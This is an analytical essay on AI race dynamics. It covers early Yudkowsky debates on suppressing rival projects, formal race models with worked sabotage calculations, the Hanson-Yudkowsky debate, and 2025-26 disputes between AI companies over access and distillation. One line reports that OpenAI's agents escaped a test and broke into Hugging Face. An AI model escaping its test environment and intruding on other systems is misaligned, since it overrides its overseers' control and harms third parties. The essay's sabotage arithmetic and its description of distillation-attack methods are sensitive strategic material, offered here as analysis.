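Yudkowsky's principle allowed a good deal of force. He wrote that any project that deliberately moves against you or your technology is fair game. He took this from anarcho-capitalism, a philosophy that would replace the state with private agreements and allow force only against those who use it first. In his 1999 message, he said that if den Otter's allies got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for regulating nanotechnology, even though he expected this to leave all such technologies to renegade states and criminals. The threat might deter an attack, but carrying it out would produce the result he most wanted to avoid.

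A bigger problem is that the exception covers only projects that "deliberately" move against someone, which leaves out a careless project that might kill everyone by accident. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. Ordinary law is stricter, since the police will take away dynamite that a neighbour stores in his kitchen even if he means no harm.

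Yudkowsky also made an exception for weapons that already exist. When den Otter told him that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, Yudkowsky agreed. He argued that suppressing research only does more damage, but suppressing proliferation is fine. He wanted Zyvex, a company working on nanotechnology, to conquer the world as soon as it succeeded, so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

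Another member of the list called Yudkowsky and den Otter control freaks. Den Otter replied that the United States had used up its bombs on Japan and wasn't far enough ahead of the Soviet Union, whose armies could have held out until they had their own bombs. He also thought the best way to stop a technology spreading was to hold it back for as long as possible, since AI and nanotechnology would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons.

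Den Otter was right about this. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which states can guard, but a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Waiting until someone has built one leaves very little time to stop it from spreading. The exception is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's ethical reason, because a person who can't trust himself to ask for a regulation should not try to conquer the world.

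### Converting a rival or crushing it

Yudkowsky defined suppression as coercion, "or otherwise attempting to crush the competition rather than convert it". The Singularity Institute, the non-profit where he worked, tried to convert other projects by urging them to adopt "Friendly AI", its name for AI that reliably benefits people and doesn't harm them. Many tactics meet only one of the two tests in his definition, which are whether a tactic is coercive and whether it aims to crush rivals rather than convert them.

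| Tactic | Uses coercion | Aims to end the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading a rival's researchers to work more safely | No | No |
| Persuading them to quit | No | Yes |
| Persuading the rival's funders to withdraw | No | Yes |
| Campaigning for compulsory safety inspections | Yes, through the state | No |
| Campaigning for a ban | Yes, through the state | Yes |
| Breaking into the rival's computers | Yes | Yes |

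Truthfully warning a funder that a project may kill people shouldn't count as suppression, because the funder would want to know. Defining suppression as any attempt to end a project is therefore too broad. Defining it as coercion would allow the warning but rule out compulsory inspections, although most projects would survive an inspection more easily than the loss of their funding.

One way to tell converting a rival from crushing it is to ask what happens when the rival says no. Someone who is only trying to convert it must then find a better argument or give up. Den Otter's plan to talk scientists out of dangerous research sounds like conversion, but he told Yudkowsky that some of them would resist even the harshest psychological warfare and might require "more drastic measures". Scientists who expect drastic measures will hide their work from anyone who comes to argue. The line between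 converting and crushing is blurred, but it is still practical to stick to converting, because rivals are more likely to listen to people who will accept a refusal.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them their own values: profit, or political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would not prevent this, because wealthy organisations could buy their breakthroughs and governments could seize them. Hibbard didn't think persuasion would be enough, so he wanted a strong public movement to push elected governments into regulating AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules.

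Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over. He thought that giving an AI any intended values was so hard that an organisation with selfish aims would destroy the world, and itself, before it could take over. He also thought that nobody could be forced to build a Friendly AI against their will. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, thought Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Officials have time to watch AI and correct their rules if it improves gradually, but not if one system suddenly improves itself far beyond the others.

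Later that month, Yudkowsky asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, and said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed to name one. Hibbard answered with a draft rule that would require any learning machine capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second to start with human happiness as its only goal. Software trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language would measure that happiness.

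Hibbard suggested enforcing the rule through either a government monopoly on such machines or licences for private projects, with inspectors inside each design team. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could require powerful chips to stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The police could recruit informers to find secret projects, and treaties could set up international inspections like those for nuclear materials.

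Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the goal by making quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to behave well until it had the power to do so. This is a good objection, because a system that maximises a measure of happiness need not make anyone happy. A law requiring that goal might have been worse than no law. Yudkowsky also thought Congress couldn't understand how little it knew.

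But Hibbard's plan for enforcement survives these objections. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no court could verify that an AI would turn out friendly, and he was probably right, but inspectors can count the chips in a building without knowing anything about friendliness. Hibbard's figures are out of date, since a single leading AI chip can now do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, but only a few companies can make such chips. Without the happiness rule, Hibbard's draft looks a lot like what Yudkowsky later wanted.

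In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the Institute's design without governments?

### From haste to a halt

Yudkowsky had already given up on rushing to build AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dated the change to late 2002, when he realised that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal. He still opposed regulation in May 2003, as his exchange with Hibbard shows.

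In 2001 he had estimated that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of it, so a careless project wouldn't have a huge advantage. By 2008 he thought that very few possible designs would be safe and that the plans he heard from other researchers wouldn't produce one.

Yudkowsky admitted that he used to argue against slowing down on the grounds that careless projects would get there first. He thought that people who make this argument can vividly imagine losing to a competitor but can't really imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. He had come to see that even the most careful project in the world may not be careful enough, and that nothing is gained by making a fatal mistake before a worse project does.

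This is a complete answer only if the hurried project would almost certainly fail. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, noted that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival isn't always wrong, though people are biased when they judge whether to do it. Suppose your careful project has a 50% chance of being safe but only a 20% chance of finishing first, and your rival's has a 10% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 18%. If cutting corners raises your chance of finishing first to 60%, it improves the overall chance as long as your hurried project is still more than about 23% likely to be safe. Yudkowsky thought a hurried project's chance of being safe was close to zero.

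Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented that Friendly AI would probably take longer to build than the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to finish first or affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had to put his rivals and the time pressure out of his mind to see the problem at all. This may be good advice for a researcher, but it doesn't stop the rivals, and if both men were right, everyone would die before Yudkowsky finished.

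A worldwide halt would close this gap, but Yudkowsky was slow to call for one. Around 2010 the Singularity Institute was still arguing that the benefits of AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI models, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares made the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Mindplex, he now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because nobody can inspect how today's systems work. He would count a treaty enforced by bombing as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

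He has answered the reason about outlaws more directly than his other three old reasons. The *Time* article called for international agreements to keep banned work from moving elsewhere, and for states to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. He has also changed his mind about who builds the AI. If every builder would fail, little is lost by leaving the work to the less scrupulous ones.

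Yudkowsky has partly answered the argument from self-doubt. In the 2008 post he used self-doubt as a reason for caution, writing that someone who doesn't know whether the ground is mined should stay off it. That is a good reason to stop your own project, but stopping other people by force requires much more confidence in your own judgement. He was once just as confident that there would be a nanotechnological war, which never came. He says that his early mistakes taught him to reason better, but people asked to risk a war may want more reassurance than that.

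The *Time* article partly addresses how the camps could reach a truce, arguing that China would have to see that the United States wasn't seeking an advantage. A ban that also binds its sponsors gives rivals less reason to retaliate. But the opposing camp that Yudkowsky described in 2000 still exists. In the debate that Mindplex reported, the transhumanist Max More argued that advanced AI could save everyone now alive from dying of old age, so for him a halt would suppress the technology most likely to save his life.

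Neither the 2008 post nor the *Time* article addresses the worry that regulation spreads from one technology to the next. Yudkowsky once called public panic about the future the greatest danger, but the treaty he now wants would probably depend on a great deal of public alarm.

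## How does rivalry change the odds of survival?

Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about how to treat rivals, but neither had a way to calculate how much danger the rivalry itself added. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to calculate this with a race model, a mathematical model in which competing teams trade safety for speed. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

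### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can be any number from 0 to µ with equal probability. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.

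Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster, which was roughly den Otter's view of any Power other than himself.

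The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams usually differ in skill by more than the one point either could gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and the most reckless one wins, so in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

### When everyone can see who is ahead

Suppose there are two teams, and both know the capability gap, D, between them. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win.

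If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − D, so winning is worth s − D. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team therefore accepts defeat if

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

So the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. If it takes more precautions than that, the trailing team will take few enough to win. A threat by the trailing team to run even greater risks would be a bluff, since it would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a very dangerous one. The leader always wins, so its safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster would kill everyone, that is the chance of survival.

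| Capability gap | Survival at enmity 1 | Survival at enmity 0.5 | Survival at enmity 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 100% |

In this model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution. All the danger comes from a leading team that could have built a safe AI but skips precautions because a rival is close behind.

### What the teams know about each other

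Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which the teams know less. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n).

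If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the biggest risks. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
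| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams makes the race closer. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking big risks.

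Complete ignorance is always safest, but private knowledge can be either safer or riskier than public knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge secret, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

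These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaced that rule with a weighted lottery between two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets the weights. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 88% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

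In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Unless decisiveness is high, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. By that test, the case for secrecy is stronger in a race to train a larger version of today's models than in a search for a new method. Secrecy can also prolong an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

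### Adding sabotage

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include attacks between teams, so the figures in this part are an illustration based on their formula, not their results. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and sabotage reduces the victim's capability.

If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the chance of survival is 40%. If the trailing team then damages the leader's systems and cuts the gap to 0.2, the leader still wins but can take only half the precautions, and the chance of survival falls to 20%. If instead a leader that is 0.2 ahead damages the trailing team's systems until the gap is 0.4, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 40%.

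An attack by the leader improves the odds of survival in this calculation, which assumes that the victim neither retaliates nor becomes more hostile. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and the gap at 0.2, so survival is 40%. If the attack doubles the gap to 0.4 but also raises enmity to 1, survival is still 40%. The attack helps only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

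A covert attack can improve the leader's prospects, but only if the risk of discovery is low enough. Suppose an attack would widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, and enmity would stay at 0.5 if the victim never found out but rise to 1 if it did. The chance of survival would then rise from 40% to 60% if the attack stayed secret and fall to 30% if it didn't. On average, the attack lowers the chance of survival if the chance of discovery is more than two in three.

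A third team also limits how much the leader can gain by attacking the second. If the teams' capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the chance of survival is 20%. Destroying the second team raises it to only 30%, because the third team is still close behind. In a race with several strong competitors, a leader would have to cripple most of them to feel safe.

A trailing team benefits from sabotage only if it overtakes its rival. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the chance of survival is 80% and the trailing team's expected payoff is 0.4. If sabotage only halves the gap, the chance of survival falls to 40% and the team's payoff to 0.2. To gain, the team has to finish more than 0.2 ahead, which means shifting the gap by more than 0.6. But at an enmity of 1, a loser gets nothing whatever happens, so a trailing team has nothing to lose from even a clumsy attack that mainly makes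 a disaster more likely. A trailing team is therefore most likely to attempt sabotage if it considers defeat as bad as death.

Lowering enmity can achieve as much as sabotage. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader could make complete safety viable by widening the gap to 0.5 or by lowering enmity to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Bitter rivals would struggle to arrange these, but a failed attempt to cooperate does less damage than a failed attack.

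### Laggards that gamble

In the 2013 model the trailing team always loses, so its recklessness matters only as a threat to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the trailing side can deploy risky technology itself. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

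Whether a close race is dangerous then depends on how hostile the laggard is and how far behind it is. If it is only moderately hostile or is very far behind, it doesn't gamble on cutting corners to get ahead, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it does cut corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck won't risk disqualification by taking a shortcut, and those hopelessly behind give up. Runners a little way back are the most tempted to cheat.

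This undermines the case for a leader sabotaging its rivals. An attack that moved a hostile rival from level to slightly behind could lead it to gamble. To prevent that, the attack would have to set the rival back so far that it lost hope of catching up, and a leader could hardly be sure of doing that to a large company or a state.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. If a dangerous version becomes somewhat less dangerous, a state that would have left it alone may decide to use it. This happens more readily when enmity is low. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. This finding is a reason to check what rivals would do with shared safety research, though it doesn't show that sharing is usually harmful.

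A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, gives a laggard a reason to stay out of the race. The leader offers to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays away from one particular type of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state close to a decisive military advantage gives its rivals reason to strike first, unless they don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or still think they can win. A project that needs enormous data centres would be very hard to hide, and states that are racing presumably do understand the stakes. The main protection against attack is therefore a race close enough that rivals still think they can win, but in the 2013 model a close race also makes the leader cut corners. A bigger lead may therefore reduce the risk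 of an accident while raising the risk of war. At an enmity of 1, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance of survival, but a 50% chance of a war that nobody survives would cancel that gain.

They add that a state can win the race, control its superintelligence and still lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home. The survival figures above don't include this risk.

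Katzke and Futerman illustrate their case for restraint with an example in which two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even quite unreliable inspections could be enough to justify restraint. But the threshold is this low because the example values mutual restraint ten times as highly as a mutual race, and a government that thought it could win safely would choose different numbers.

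None of these race models includes sabotage as a move. The closest work is Bas and Coe's 2016 model, in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the expected time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether a programme exists. If AI is similar, the danger of attack would grow as a project neared success. But the strong state in that model isn't racing, so the model doesn't show how an AI developer would divide its effort between building and attacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses threats of sabotage between states without a formal model, and warns that such threats can keep AI progress slow only if states can see and reach one another's projects.

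### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests some of these ideas on people. In its game, the Unsafe option earns more in each round but adds to the player's own risk of a disaster. A disaster counts only against whoever is ahead, and players don't know which round will be the last.

Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Differences in risk appetite alone didn't explain this. The result fits the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, and suggests that setting a rival back may make that rival more reckless.

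The experiment can't show how people would behave if a rival's accident could kill them. In the game, each player's risk affects only that player, so someone who falls behind has no reason to worry about the leader's carelessness. Players who shared the danger might be more careful, or they might conclude that they had little control over it and race anyway.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game to leading language models and extends it to more than two companies. People played in more varied ways, while the models followed extreme policies. Simulations that replace people with language models could therefore misrepresent how executives would behave, though such simulations may become more relevant if companies let AI systems make these decisions.

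### Does the winner take everything?

High enmity makes most sense if the first project to succeed gains lasting control over the others. Robin Hanson argued against this winner-take-all assumption in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson argued that people can treat any important technology as a total war, and that this belief creates the war. If you think the other side will accept only complete victory, you stop cooperating with it, and it has to treat you the same way. He thought most conflicts take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners rarely do the losers much harm. In his view, anyone who claimed that AI was different needed a very good argument that didn't rely on everyone expecting it to be different.

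Yudkowsky answered with three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that no project dominates, even if projects share nothing. It might be steeper, so that one project dominates unless projects share their discoveries. Or there might be a cliff, where a single discovery lets one project take over even after years of sharing. He agreed that expecting a war can cause one if progress is steep, but he thought AI had a cliff.

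In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson suggested that rivals could share information, join together or buy shares in each other. Buying shares lowers enmity directly. Suppose two companies care only about money and start with an enmity of 1. If each buys a quarter of the other, each values its rival's success a third as much as its own, and enmity falls to about 0.67. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 30%. If each owned half of the other, neither would care who won, and both could take every precaution. Competition law might forbid such an exchange, and the United States and China can't buy shares in each other.

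Hanson's "Shared AI Wins" disputes that the cliff exists. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs would find it almost impossible to exchange what they had learned, so one system would have to improve on its own. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on standards, after which groups that share improvements beat those who work alone from scratch. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and much of modern computing in the 1960s while trying to build tools that would help it build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position.

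The record since then mostly favours Hanson over Yudkowsky. Developers have settled on broadly similar methods, ideas spread quickly between them, and several companies are still close competitors. But Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and today's developers have made a lot of progress by doing something like that. He was more accurate in saying that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows, since developers train their models on vast amounts of human writing. This record doesn't rule out a cliff later, if AI systems become able to improve themselves without human help.

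A world with many winners isn't automatically safer either. In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but if two developers deploy powerful systems and each is 80% likely to be safe, the chance that neither fails is 64%, assuming the failures are independent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state can leave some of the safety work to the other. Hanson's argument therefore gives developers a reason to be less hostile, but it helps humanity survive only if accidents in such a world are small enough to recover from.

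### Does safety always slow a project down?

In the score c − s, every precaution counts as lost speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same assumption, stating that human-level general AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 model, objected that a team's AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all.

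If the model is changed so that precautions up to a safety level f don't slow a team down, no team gains by going below f. The trailing team then can't catch a leader whose safety level is f + D or less, where D is the gap between the teams. At an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 20% if f is 0, but 70% if f is 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.5 that every team had to obey would have the same effect. The leader would be safer than the minimum requires because it could use its lead to take extra precautions.

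The size of f in practice depends on the kind of safety. Customers notice when an AI makes things up or deletes their files, so a developer that neglects these faults loses sales. But customers can't judge the chance that a future system will escape control, so the free precautions are probably not the ones that matter most for survival.

The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay. In 2008 Hanson asked whether the main worry was how winning projects would treat losers or whether AIs would turn on their makers. Yudkowsky chose the second, and said that nobody, himself included, knew how to build a safe AI. Suppose he was right and even full precautions give only a 10% chance of success. The teams would make the same choices, because every payoff shrinks in the same proportion. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of survival would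 be 2%, and ending the rivalry would raise it only to 10%. Figures like these would support the worldwide halt that he later called for.

### One more careful project

People who fear careless AI developers sometimes start a careful one. The 2013 model suggests that this usually backfires, but it assumes that all teams are equally willing to cut corners. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of survival is 40%. Adding a team with a capability of 0.3 doesn't change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, and most of those programmes would have been too far behind the leaders to affect the odds. Adding a team with a capability of 0.8 instead narrows the gap between the top two teams to 0.1 and lowers the chance of survival to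 10%.

If everyone knows that the newcomer will never cut corners, the newcomer isn't a threat and the chance of survival stays at 40%. But it has little hope of winning, because its capability would have to be one point above the leader's. If the team already in second place promised never to cut corners and the leader believed it, the leader could take every precaution and the chance of survival would be 100%. That promise is hard to believe because the team would have to keep it even if a hostile rival was winning.

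A careful project might also build an AI that is safer at any given speed. Suppose the existing projects have a 20% chance of producing a safe AI, and a newcomer has a 10% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of being safe if it does. If nobody else reacts, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 24%. But if the newcomer's arrival makes the others hurry and their chance of producing a safe AI falls below about 15.6%, the newcomer has lowered the overall odds of survival.

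The newcomer also needs staff and computers, which it may have to take from existing projects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A careful project that recruits its competitors' most safety-minded researchers may make those competitors more dangerous.

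The calculation changes again if every project is a separate danger, whoever finishes first. Five projects that are each 90% likely to avoid disaster have a 59% chance of all avoiding it. Adding a sixth that is 95% safe lowers this to 56%. But if the sixth project shares its safety methods and the others use them, it can make up for the danger it adds, even without winning, by raising each of the other five from 90% to 91%.

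## How do AI companies act against one another today?

Nobody has publicly shown that one AI developer deliberately sabotaged another in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, but they had escaped from a test and weren't acting on the company's orders. Most documented conflict is milder. Companies have refused to sell to each other, accused each other of copying, gone to court, hired each other's staff and paid for opposing political campaigns.

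AI developers are also each other's suppliers and customers, although race models treat them as separate teams. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX trained its Grok 4.5 model on the same computing capacity that it leases to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Programmers also use models from several developers in one coding tool. A company can therefore hurt a rival just by ending a contract.

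### Cutting off access

AI developers use their terms of service to restrict competitors. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic forbids customers to use its Claude models to build competing products. A developer that pays to use a rival's model can easily breach such terms, because its own business is building competing products.

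Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, alleging a breach of its terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude Code, its programming tool, while preparing to launch GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this a direct violation of its terms (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI said such comparisons were standard in the industry, called the decision disappointing, and said it had not cut off Anthropic in return.

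OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later, so the cut-off came too late to slow that model. It could still have affected safety work, because some of OpenAI's comparisons covered how the models respond to requests involving self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The two companies published safety tests of each other's models later that month, but had run them before the cut-off. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't say whether OpenAI would qualify. This exception is good in principle but hard to apply, because an engineer who checks whether a rival's model handles self-harm better is doing both safety work and product development.

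Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that Anthropic was short of computing power and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf's customers lost a product they were using. OpenAI never bought the company. Google hired its leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, took over the rest. It isn't clear that the loss of Claude had anything to do with the failed purchase or the breakup of the company.

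### The dispute over Cursor

A similar dispute in 2026 ended differently. On 14 August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, another coding tool, for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract also gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands, so it had to decide before seeing how SpaceX would behave.

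Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could also have used the same models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

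When the deadline came on 12 November, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. It lets the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, offer all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

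OpenAI's notice therefore worked as a bargaining move, whatever its original purpose. It didn't interrupt anyone's access, and with only 5% of the traffic at stake, it could hardly have slowed SpaceX's own research. OpenAI got stronger promises about its complaint, though outsiders can't tell how strong they are. The outcome was better than the game tables in the first section would suggest for two companies that trust each other so little, and it was possible because they had a contract to renegotiate.

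Anthropic withdrew Claude from the coding tool Windsurf when OpenAI wanted to buy it, but when SpaceX bought Cursor, another coding tool, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude there. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* quotes Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, as "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX". SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. Claude already had a large share of Cursor's traffic, so staying there was profitable. Anthropic was also renting computers from SpaceX by then, and a company is less likely to offend a rival it depends on.

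### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to give similar ones. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model without permission.

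Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several ways to get more than plain answers from a rival's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gives the model being trained a method to imitate as well as a result. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from scores.

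Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so buyers there went through resellers. The resellers ran networks of fake accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. A single prompt from such a network can look like an ordinary request for data analysis, but Anthropic says it recognises a campaign when variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

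American companies have made these main accusations against Chinese developers:

| Made public | Accuser | Accused | Stated scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity by over 15,000 users |

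DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies that Anthropic accused, but it accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, with an average of roughly 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why the campaigns were hard to notice.

On 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused a leading Chinese lab of training on its models' outputs. OpenAI said the campaign had begun in July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. A month later, The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used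 OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

### How good is the evidence?

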